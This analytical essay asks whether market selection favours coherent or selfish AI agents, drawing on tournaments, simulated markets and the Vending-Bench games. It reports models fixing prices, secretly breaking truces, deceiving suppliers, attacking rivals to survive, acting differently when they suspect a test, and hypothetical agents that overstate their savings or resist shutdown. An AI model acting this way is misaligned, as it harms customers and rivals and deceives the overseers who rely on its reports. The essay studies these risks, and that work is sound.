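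Unlike a market that removes losers, the archive also gives every agent that can still edit code some chance of becoming a parent, however low its score. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and harsher selection might have eliminated them. A version that always modified the latest working agent did worse overall, as did a version in which the original agent made all the modifications.

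The agent that evolved on a fixed test, SWE-bench, still scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. This shows that its skills transferred, but not whether its priorities would stay the same in another kind of work.

### Exploiters and specialists

Open competition could strengthen the pressure for coherence, because new exploiters keep appearing. Suppose a firm can pay $100 to block one scheme or $2,000 to make all its agent's choices consistent. In a simulation with only five schemes, blocking them all is cheaper, at $500. If new schemes keep arriving, consistency becomes cheaper once there are more than twenty. A closed simulation could therefore underestimate the value of coherence.

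But an open system also creates niches, where an agent can do well without being good at everything. Hughes and colleagues describe POET, which trains a population of agents, each paired with an environment that changes as the agent learns. POET produces a varied population of specialists, even though it sometimes moves agents between environments.

Whether generalists or specialists do better seems to depend on whether one agent has to face every challenge. Each new warrior in Digital Red Queen must face all the earlier winners, which favors generalists. A program in Tierra deals only with other programs within reach, and narrow parasites can thrive. The owners of AI agents could often choose either arrangement. The 294 specialist warriors together covered more of the human opponents than the strong generalist did, so a firm that knows which specialist to use may not need a generalist.

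These systems are evidence that exploitation can arise without anyone designing it and that, in one game, a growing set of rivals makes programs more general. None of the experiments measured coherence, and warriors and Tierran programs don't even choose between goods.

Specialists can still cost their owner money when their priorities differ. Suppose a shop's sales agent pays customers $30 to accept a week's delay, while its support agent charges $10 to cancel one. A customer can take the $30, pay $10 to cancel the delay, and keep $20 while still getting the order on the original date. Each agent may be consistent within its own job. The shop could solve the problem by having both agents use the same price for a week's delay, which would make the firm more coherent and leave the agents as specialized as before.

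## How much of the result does the designer of the environment put in?

Even an open-ended system has a designer. Ray decided that programs in Tierra could run each other's code, and without that choice its parasites could not have evolved. The designer of a simulated market likewise decides how customers choose, what agents may do to each other and what happens to an agent that cheats. The classic warning about such choices came from the repeated prisoner's dilemma more than forty years ago.

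### The tournaments that tit for tat won

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers to submit programs for the game. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was the program with the most total points. This was tit for tat, which averaged 504 points a match. Two players that always cooperate would get 600 each. Axelrod sent out an analysis of the results, then ran a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit for tat won again.

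Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear, and he presented his findings as a guide to playing the game well. Hundreds of publications later recommended tit for tat for real conflicts. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-examined the scores of the first tournament and argued that tit for tat's success depended on Axelrod's choices.

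The choice of entrants mattered most. Eight of the 15 programs were nice, and each scored about 600 points against any other nice program, so their ranking depended on how they did against the programs that weren't nice. Two of those, which Axelrod called kingmakers, had a particularly large effect. Tit for tat scored 597 against each of them, while the other seven nice programs averaged only 343 against one and 277 against the other. If we remove both kingmakers from the published scores, tit for tat's average falls to 490 and it drops from first place to eighth, behind every other nice program.

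Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won 11.0% of these tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30.0% and 24.8%.

This is weaker evidence against tit for tat than it looks. Both of those programs scored 600 to tit for tat's 595, which are the exact scores when a program cooperates for 198 moves and then defects twice (198 × 3 + 5 + 1 against 198 × 3 + 0 + 1). They seem to have won many finals by exploiting the fixed match length, with a margin of less than 1%. Axelrod had already prevented this in his second tournament by making the length random.

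The criterion for success made a bigger difference. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to score fewer points (a correlation of −0.45). So owners who keep the agents that earn the most could select for opposite traits from owners who keep the agents that beat their rivals. The evidence on payoffs is weaker. Rapoport and colleagues only conjecture that tit for tat would lose if a single defection did much more damage, though they cite simulations in which different payoffs produced different winners.

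In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the second tournament with the surviving code, and tit for tat won again. But when they entered every strategy in a modern library of more than 250, the best of Axelrod's entrants came 16th. Nearly all the strategies above it had learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats what earns rewards.

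The researchers also added between one and four new strategies to Axelrod's original field, and tit for tat still won a large share of these tournaments. They attribute this to how well the original field suited tit for tat rather than to the strength of the strategy. A result can survive many small changes to an environment because the features that favor it remain.

### One setting, many outcomes

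A single number set by the designer can affect the result as much as the list of entrants. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they could gather food, trade, fight or rest. Each agent used up some food every turn and died when it ran out. Survivors left no copies in these runs, so this was not a selection experiment, but it shows how a designer can influence the result by changing only the amount of food agents use per turn.

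| Upkeep cost | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

The agents seldom traded at a cost of 4 but traded more than twice as much at a cost of 5, so a researcher who tried only one of these costs would have missed the difference. Pasichnyk interprets the results as a curve, with cooperation highest under moderate pressure, but the shape of the curve depends on how trade is measured. The trade count at a cost of 7 was low largely because the game ended after 20 turns. Trade per turn was the second highest there, and attempts to trade made up a larger share of actions (9.5%) than at any other cost. Most costs were also tested only once, and a configuration error left out a cost of 3.

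In another run, Pasichnyk made survival easy and had agents compete for mates. There were no attacks, compared with 76 in one of the other runs with easy survival. But this run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions such as sending messages, so we can't tell which change stopped the fighting.

### What the prompt offers

The designer of a language-model experiment also writes the description of the world that the agents read. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) is based on Sugarscape, an older simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The researchers concluded that some models picked up survival instincts from human writing.

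The researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, but they did tell them in the prompt that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get some. Every turn, the agents filled in a form with a line for naming an agent to attack. Softer wording, such as "attack" alone, gave similar results in preliminary tests. The researchers don't report testing a version of the prompt that left out death or the energy gained by killing, which would have been a better test of what the prompt contributed.

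Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the model's earlier aggression therefore reflected a real instinct rather than game-playing. The model could equally be acting out whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. The percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that attacks fell from five to one. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time.

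Five of the eight models never attacked under either wording of the prompt, so the wording alone did not determine the result. Killing was possible and useful in the environment, but whether it happened depended on the model.

In another test, the researchers asked agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping into it would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in 33.3% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. The researchers interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. But the models that always obeyed advanced only about 7 steps through the poison on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent whose only goal was the treasure would also have had good reason to hesitate.

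### A year with a vending machine

The most widely reported simulations of AI agents in business come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents run shops and other ventures. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, negotiates and sets prices. Some suppliers are dishonest, and customers can ask for refunds. The agent's score is its final bank balance.

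Andon Labs says the benchmark measures whether a model can "stay coherent", meaning it keeps running the business effectively over a long period. Neither this kind of coherence nor the planning that Chiu and colleagues measured in their job market requires consistent preferences.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade, and report rivals for unfair behavior. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 games, every email to management received the same automatic reply and nothing else happened. The agents were instructed to make more money than the others.

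The results changed from one group of models to the next:

| Games in 2026 | Models | Number of games | Agreements between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did. |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol 2 and Kimi 1. |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None colluded, though all three deceived suppliers. |

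Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the June results and 24 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap that wide about 10% of the time. The September results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), are even less certain, because four games without collusion are compatible with a true collusion rate as high as 53%.

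### Why agents might collude there

Much of the temptation to undercut rivals comes from the customers. In the Arena, they almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one July game, all the agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and after the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

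Suppose that three machines sell a total of 30 bottles a day, and each bottle costs them $1.50. If all agree to charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and earns $6.50 a day. If they undercut each other until the price reaches $1.50, they earn nothing. But an agent that charges $2.14 while the others keep to the agreement sells all 30 bottles and earns $19.20 a day. If its rivals notice the next day and the agreement ends for good, it has earned about three days' worth of the agreed profit. If they take a week to notice, it has earned about 21 days' worth. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi in July and didn't tell it for a week.

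Cheating is most attractive when the agreement has little time left. The benchmark ends after one year and scores only the final balance, so an agent loses nothing by cheating in the last few days. A real shop would have to deal with the same suppliers and rivals the following week.

The calculation would change if customers mostly used the nearest machine. Cutting the price by 10 cents might then attract only one extra buyer a day. The agent would sell 11 bottles at a profit of 55 cents each, or $6.05 in total, which is less than the $6.50 it already earned. Prices could stay at $2.15 without any agreement, so a researcher would see the same high prices even though the agents were not colluding.

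Enforcement would matter too. The agreement earns each agent $650 over 100 days, but a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine would cost $1,000 on average, so a seller that cared only about money would stay out of it. The simulation has no chance of a fine, so it can show what agents do when nobody enforces the law, but not how often they would break it if somebody did.

These features made collusion tempting, but the balances don't show that it was profitable. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in the June games and finished last. In July, Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds over the six games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. An owner who copied the richest agents would have dropped Fable 5. Fable 5 may have lost for other reasons, such as poor stock management, so Andon Labs would have to run the same models with and without email between rivals to measure the effect of collusion.

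The agents also did not behave like pure profit-seekers. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect. This behavior could come from pursuing a single goal while trying to avoid punishment, but it could also come from separate habits, some of them honest, that training instilled to different degrees.

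### Agents that suspect a test

The agents sometimes wrote in their reasoning that nothing around them was real. Fable 5 considered withholding a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 considered whether agreeing on prices counted as collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%.

Simulation awareness is an agent's recognition, expressed or inferred, that its situation is a test and not real. It can discourage misconduct as well as excuse it. In one case, Opus 4.8 rejected a price-fixing deal because it was probably against the rules. Andon Labs thinks the model was worried about penalties built into the simulation, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on ethical grounds.

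An agent that colludes in a test might behave honestly with real customers, and an agent that behaves well in a test might be doing so for the examiner. Suppose that agents believe they are in a test in a share a of runs. If they collude at rate t when they believe this and at rate r when they don't, the researcher observes

a · t + (1 − a) · r.

If agents collude in 70% of all runs and suspect a test in half of all runs, then r, the collusion rate among agents that take the situation to be real, could be anything from 40% (if agents that suspect a test always collude) to 100% (if they collude 40% of the time). If agents suspect a test in 90% of runs, r could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so we learn nothing about it from the experiment.

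Sorting the runs by what agents write about the simulation would help only a little. An agent may suspect a test without mentioning it. It may also bring up the simulation to excuse cheating it has already decided on, which is how Andon Labs interprets some of Fable 5's reasoning. In that case, runs that mention the simulation would contain more cheating even if believing in the simulation had no effect on behavior.

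Suspecting a test can also affect how well an agent does its job. Claude Fable 5.2 had read the paper on Vending-Bench and recalled how the simulation sets demand, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. An owner who selected agents by their balance would have rejected it, perhaps partly for caution that it wouldn't show in a real shop. However, the earlier Fable 5 had also done poorly, so we can't attribute the whole result to suspicion.

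One remedy is to make the simulation more realistic. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the second version of Vending-Bench added real-world complications, including dishonest suppliers. But a model trained on descriptions of these complications can use them to detect that it is being tested. A designer could leave the details of a new simulation unpublished, but that would make the simulation harder for others to check.

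A test with real customers removes the problem, because an agent that dismissed them as simulated would be wrong. Andon Labs was already monitoring seven real vending machines with more than 500 users by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), though a company can't rerun a real year six times. An agent may also mistake a real shop for a test. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from reality as reliably as people can tell a video game from life.

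### A rule that seemed to work

A designer can also produce an effect by accident. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) describe how this happened in their simulation of hotel bookings, where language models played buyers and sellers. The researchers tested two platform rules. One stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing buyers to take optional extras such as breakfast or a view.

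Welfare here is roughly what a booking is worth to the buyer minus what it costs the seller. The two rules together seemed to raise it by 87.4 units with the smallest model, 35.0 with a medium one and 28.8 with the largest. But sellers under the rules also filled in a different form, which listed a basic room and separate extras, and the buyer's software picked the best combination. Sellers without the rules offered a single package that the buyer could only accept or reject.

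The form alone can create welfare. A room might be worth $100 to the buyer and cost the hotel $60, while breakfast is worth $5 and costs $12. Selling them together creates $105 − $72 = $33 of value. If the form lets the buyer decline breakfast, the booking creates $100 − $60 = $40, whether or not the platform has any rules.

When Zhu and Chang gave everyone the same form and the same way of choosing, the gains became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. Only the −13.9 was clearly different from zero. They then reran the four buyers for whom the rules had seemed to help the largest model most. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, and that could easily have been chance.

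The simulation had a problem of construct validity, the degree to which an experiment contains and measures what its conclusion is about. A conclusion about self-interested sellers, for example, requires sellers that are self-interested. Zhu and Chang tested this by telling the sellers more forcefully to pursue profit, and average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. The test was small, with three buyers and two conversations each, but it is a useful warning for selection experiments that try to create maximizers by instructing agents to maximize.

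The researchers also replaced the language models with two scripted sellers. The first always made the most profitable offer. Because it could charge buyers everything a booking was worth to them, it made the most profit by including every extra that was worth more to them than it cost to provide, and no others. Welfare was already at its maximum, and the two rules lowered it by 24.5. The second seller forced buyers to take extras that cost more to provide than they were worth, and the rules then raised welfare by 18.7. Whether the rules helped or hurt therefore depended on which seller the designer put into the market.

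Zhu and Chang propose four checks before anyone draws a policy conclusion from such a simulation:

- Agents respond to the incentives they are supposed to have.
- The conditions differ only in the rule being tested.
- The effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs.
- The results count what every party gains and loses.

By these standards, they judge their original result invalid and their corrected one inconclusive, but they don't conclude that the rules are useless. The donor game had no neutral condition for comparison, so it would fail the second check if a researcher credited its results to selection.

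### Varying the environment on purpose

Every experiment needs an environment, so the fact that someone designed it is not in itself an objection. Researchers can measure how much a design choice affects the result by also running the alternatives. Pasichnyk's upkeep cost would be an arbitrary assumption if a study used only one setting, but five settings with enough runs at each could show how the amount of trade depends on the pressure to survive. The experiment with scripted sellers tested an assumption about sellers in the same way.

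Andon Labs could test how much its design choices affect collusion by varying three of them: whether customers always choose the cheapest machine or mostly use the nearest one, whether rivals have email, and whether the simulation fines cartels. These choices combine into eight markets, and playing 12 games in each would give 96 games, 48 for each setting of each feature. A difference as large as 75% against 33% would then be far too big for chance to explain, whereas chance could explain a difference of that size in the 24 runs with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

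It is important to test combinations of features instead of changing one at a time. In Zhu and Chang's corrected simulation with the largest model, each of two rules slightly lowered welfare on its own (by 3.5 and 8.4), but together they raised it by 23.8. These figures come from one conversation per buyer in each condition, so they may not hold up. If they do, a researcher who tested the rules separately would have rejected both.

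If cartels formed in all eight markets, the claim that agents tend to collude would no longer depend on any of the three choices. If they formed only where nobody imposed fines, the finding would be narrower but easier to use, because anyone can find out whether a real market has an enforcer. We would learn more from either result than from rerunning the original Arena with newer models.

The designer still decides which features to vary. Testing every combination of ten features with two settings each would require 1,024 markets, and the designer may have left out the feature that matters most. Axelrod's second tournament had more than four times as many programs as the first and random match lengths, yet its mix of programs still happened to suit tit for tat. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking critics of the result to design some of the environments. Simulation awareness is harder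 to vary, because a designer can tell an agent that its customers are real but can't make the agent believe it.

A good first step in studying coherence would be to copy the scripted sellers. Researchers could place two scripted agents in a simulated market, identical except that one has circular preferences and the other a consistent ranking, and compare their earnings. If both earned the same, incoherence would not reduce earnings in that market. Experiments with language models there, however many rounds they ran, could not show whether competition favors coherent agents in a market where incoherence does reduce earnings.

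## What actually selects among deployed AI agents?

In a simulated market, one program applies one rule for success, whereas a deployed agent has to satisfy several groups of people who apply different rules and copy different things. For example, a shop's refund agent runs on a model that a developer trained and released. The shop chose that model over others, and an employee wrote the agent's prompt and connected its tools. A payment platform may still block the agent.

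| Level | What people keep, copy or drop | What varies | Who decides | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model weights | Weights, training data, rewards | Engineers and automated scorers | Scores on tasks and safety tests |
| Release and retirement | A finished model | Ability, running cost, behavior | The developer's managers | Expected revenue, cost, safety |
| Purchase | A model or a ready-made agent | Price, quality, speed | The firm that buys it | Results for the money, ease of installation |
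| Set-up | Prompts, tools, memories | Instructions and permissions | Employees and users | Finished work, few complaints |
| Platform | Permission to operate | Conduct toward others | The platform's owner | Its rules, customers' complaints |

The arithmetic markets removed a bankrupt agent and copied a successful one in the same step, but in deployment different people usually make these decisions separately. A platform that bans an agent doesn't install a better one, and a developer can release a new model while thousands of agents go on using the old one. An agent's traits also come from different parts of the system, such as the model and the prompt. If a firm drops an agent for rudeness, the prompt may be at fault, and the firm may keep the model and write a new prompt.

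Retirement can remove agents regardless of how well they have done. When a developer withdraws a model that only it can run, every agent built on that model has to move to another at the same time. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because users can download the weights and keep running their own copies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that old and new versions of open-weight models are used side by side. It suggests that earlier integration work may influence which version people choose, although data from a single period can't show how quickly users replace models. Five of the 16 model families compared accounted for 87.4% of the requests.

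### What buyers reward

The best evidence on purchases comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes software's requests to many companies' models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that new models there gain users rapidly, then their usage levels off within weeks. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading models are often replaced and that no model leads in every use.

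Buyers care about price but have been slow to act on it. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights nobody can download, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, although their total use was still growing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives both shares, which cover slightly different sets of models. It also mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the much cheaper DeepSeek.

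Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% and leaves the seller's revenue almost unchanged. This price pressure is much weaker than in the token market, where an agent that wrote too much went bankrupt. Firms also spend some of what they save on better models. According to a later version of the study, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

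Individual users are more likely than applications to use more than one AI system. In a survey described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users said they used at least two AI assistants, though the sample was unusually tech-savvy. But only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month covered by *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), and the median application sent all its tokens to one model. Firms that buy directly from a developer may switch even less, since OpenRouter exists partly to make switching easy. An installed agent can therefore stay in use for some time after a better one appears, a protection that agents in most experiments don't have.

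Customers also favor different traits for different uses. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that closed models' share of roleplay traffic fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. Its researchers think open models appeal to these users partly because they have fewer content filters. In programming, Anthropic's closed models accounted for more than 60% of spending for most of the period. A model that tends to refuse violent fiction could therefore lose many customers in roleplay but almost none in programming.

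### Wild or domesticated?

Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish agents even though people decide which agents to use. In his account, firms hand more work to agents that perform well and stop checking them after months without a mistake. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer, so both traits could spread even if nobody wants them.

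Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI markets meet Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree along several dimensions. AI is far from the textbook case on at least three of them:

- Companies borrow features from rivals' products, so inheritance runs sideways as well as from one version to the next.
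- Engineers make large, deliberate changes, while most biological mutations are small and random.
- People with some foresight choose which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich consider the third difference the most important and compare AI to domesticated animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Domestication in this sense means only that people control reproduction. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal AI, so a domesticated system can still be dangerous.

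Hendrycks would reply that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its workings are harder to inspect. The comparison is most convincing for obvious failures. A refund agent that misleads one customer in a thousand might never prompt an investigation.

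Deliberate redesign also makes it difficult to tell whether selection is responsible for a change. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average of any trait z into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change from parent to offspring.

Here f is an agent's fitness and f̄ is the population's average. The first term, the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, measures selection. The second term measures how offspring differ from their parents, in an average that gives fitter parents more weight.

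Suppose half of a firm's agents make circular choices 10% of the time and the other half 20%, and the firm makes 1.1 copies of each more consistent agent for every copy of a less consistent one. Selection alone lowers the average from 15% to about 14.8%. If the firm then moves every agent to a new model that makes 5 percentage points fewer circular choices, the average falls to about 9.8%. An observer who compared only the first and last averages might credit the market with making the agents more consistent, although the developer's new model accounts for 5 of the roughly 5.2 percentage points.

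### Many breeders or an ecosystem?

*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in PNAS in April 2026, distinguishes breeder selection from ecosystem selection, which arises in an open environment where nobody sets the criteria or controls copying. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

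They raise two main objections to the comparison with domestication. The first, which Boudry quotes at length, is that nobody controls all the copying, so selection looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Anyone can cheaply copy and modify open-weight models and agent templates, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that later deploys the model may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at attacking computers.

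The second objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, whereas farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which didn't affect their control over the animals. More intelligent systems may be better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The summary adds that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

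Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still selective breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and dogs became more varied because breeders wanted different things. By the same reasoning, a market with many kinds of buyers should be less likely to converge on one kind of agent, whether selfish or not. He also points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That example shows that a system can become more skilled without developing a desire for control, but a chess program can only choose moves, while many AI agents can send emails and spend money.

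In July 2026, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism with a reply by Müller and colleagues. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also expect that gaining usefulness will mean losing some control, and think the stakes justify regulation before the evidence is complete. Boudry responded in the essay *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also knew nothing of genetics and judged by what they saw. He adds that a precautionary rule can do harm if it ignores the benefits people give up.

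Müller and colleagues have the better argument on testing. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 jobs, a developer who tests it on 1,000 jobs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. A million deployed copies that each do one job a day would then fail about ten times daily, whereas a dangerous dog has no identical copies to repeat the harm.

Part of the disagreement arises because the breeder and ecosystem labels combine two questions, whether people assist with selection and whether they assist with reproduction. *Real-World Robot Evolution* separates these questions for evolving robots. People still do most of the copying of AI agents, but they could easily leave the selection to software, for instance by having it send each job to the agent with the best record. The owners would then control copying without checking which behavior earns a good record. Even when every purchase is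 deliberate, no buyer chooses the overall criteria that result from thousands of purchases. So Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, but it could still spread traits that no buyer asked for.

Human control of the fitness function doesn't solve the problem either, if people can be fooled. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage gets. In one version, fitness is the sum of real usefulness and successful deception, and evolution increases both. Suppose one refund agent saves its owner $10 a day but reports $13, while an honest rival saves and reports $12. An owner who trusts the reports will copy the first agent. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on well-defined tasks with objective scores instead of human judgment. That would help with arithmetic, but in many jobs the objective score is itself a proxy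 and has the same problems that El and Zou found in their simulated sales pitches.

Harris also shows that a system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do, so the most successful system today may not found the most successful lineage. Suppose lineage A triples in every generation, while lineage B stays the same size in the first generation and quadruples in each later one. B overtakes A in the fifth generation (256 against 243). A developer that picks models by current sales might therefore discard the one that would have designed the best successors. Without further assumptions, average fitness in the model can fall toward zero rather than rise.

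### Do buyers want one goal or reliable obedience?

This dispute is mainly about selfishness and bears on coherence only indirectly, most closely through Hendrycks's point about weak constraints. An agent that refuses to break the law, however large the profit, violates the continuity axiom. It may prefer a legal profit of $100 to one of $50, but it will take the $50 over any gamble between the $100 and a crime, however unlikely the crime is. An agent that treats fines as a business expense has no such absolute rule. If competition removes absolute rules, the surviving agents will be closer to expected-utility maximizers in the formal sense.

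But the law-abiding agent isn't easy to exploit, so it wouldn't lose money to someone like the dean. It does pass up profitable crimes, and how much that puts it at a disadvantage depends on enforcement. Many firms would also pay more for an agent that never breaks the law, because they would be liable for what it did.

The comparison with domestication also doesn't settle whether selection will favor coherent agents. The comparison is about who chooses, and a breeder can want a single-minded agent as easily as a docile one. A firm that needs an agent to manage a construction project for a year may well prefer one that never loses sight of the deadline.

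Developers of general-purpose models have to satisfy customers with opposing interests. Two rival shops may rent the same model, each wanting its agent to win customers from the other. A model that favored one shop would be a bad purchase for the other. A model that can serve both adopts whatever aim its prompt supplies, even though the two shops want opposite outcomes. Describing this as a single goal of following instructions doesn't predict which outcomes the model will work toward until someone gives it instructions. The safety argument is about an agent that carries its own goal from one job to the next, which ordinary customers have little reason to pay for.

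Buyers do have reasons to want consistency within a single job. Customers complain if a refund agent pays one claim and rejects an identical one. If the same agent also sets prices and orders stock, conflicting priorities across those tasks will waste money. The pressure for coherence should therefore grow as firms give agents broader and longer jobs. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay argues that this is already happening, since the length of the tasks that agents can handle doubles about every seven months. Selection would still favor the firm's priorities, as long as the firm could tell whether the agent shared them or only appeared to.

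Boudry's essay makes a more direct case against a single goal. It distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and serve their own survival, from the narrow, context-dependent targets that people give to software. He argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because successful deception doesn't affect whether the model is propagated. This seems right about a single copy but not about the models that follow it. If flattery keeps subscribers, the developer will see better sales and may build the next model the same way. The result could be a model with a collection of habits that please customers, which would be closer to a shard-like agent than to a maximizer.

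The purchase data can't settle the question because they record which model a firm used but not why, though they suggest that buyers choose models for particular uses. A direct test would offer firms two agents that do equally well on each task, where only one keeps the same priorities across tasks. It would then measure whether firms would pay more for the consistent agent.

### Agents made of temporary parts

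Sometimes it isn't clear what is competing. Boudry quotes Eric Drexler, who points out that one AI system may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. A shop's refund system might use one model to read the complaint, another to look for fraud and a third to write the reply, each running for a few seconds. If the shop replaces the third model with a cheaper one, it isn't obvious whether the old agent has survived.

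Selection favors different traits depending on which parts of a system people copy together. If a thousand firms add the same fraud checker to otherwise different systems, selection will favor a checker that works well with many partners. When a vendor sells the whole arrangement as a template, selection will act on how well the parts fit together, so conflicts like the one between the sales and support agents that priced a week's delay differently would put the template at a disadvantage. Competition can make the system more coherent only to the extent that firms keep or drop it as a whole, or adjust its parts to suit each other.

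Some agents also change without being copied. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents while it works. A population of such agents could become more consistent without any selection among them, because each one learned from its losses. Boudry and Friederich class growth without clear reproduction, such as that of an empire, as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

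Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a deployed system could become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They would check for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something makes those versions differ, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, sales, engagement or survival favor some versions over others.
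- It can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or a firm's internal systems.

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model changes. The records would show which parts firms copied together and how often. Researchers could then estimate how much of a change came from selection and build simulations with the right competing units. The table compares existing simulations with deployment on the features that matter most for designing such simulations.

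| Feature | Typical selection experiment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | One fixed rule, such as profit or points | Criteria that differ between developers, buyers, users and platforms, and change over time |
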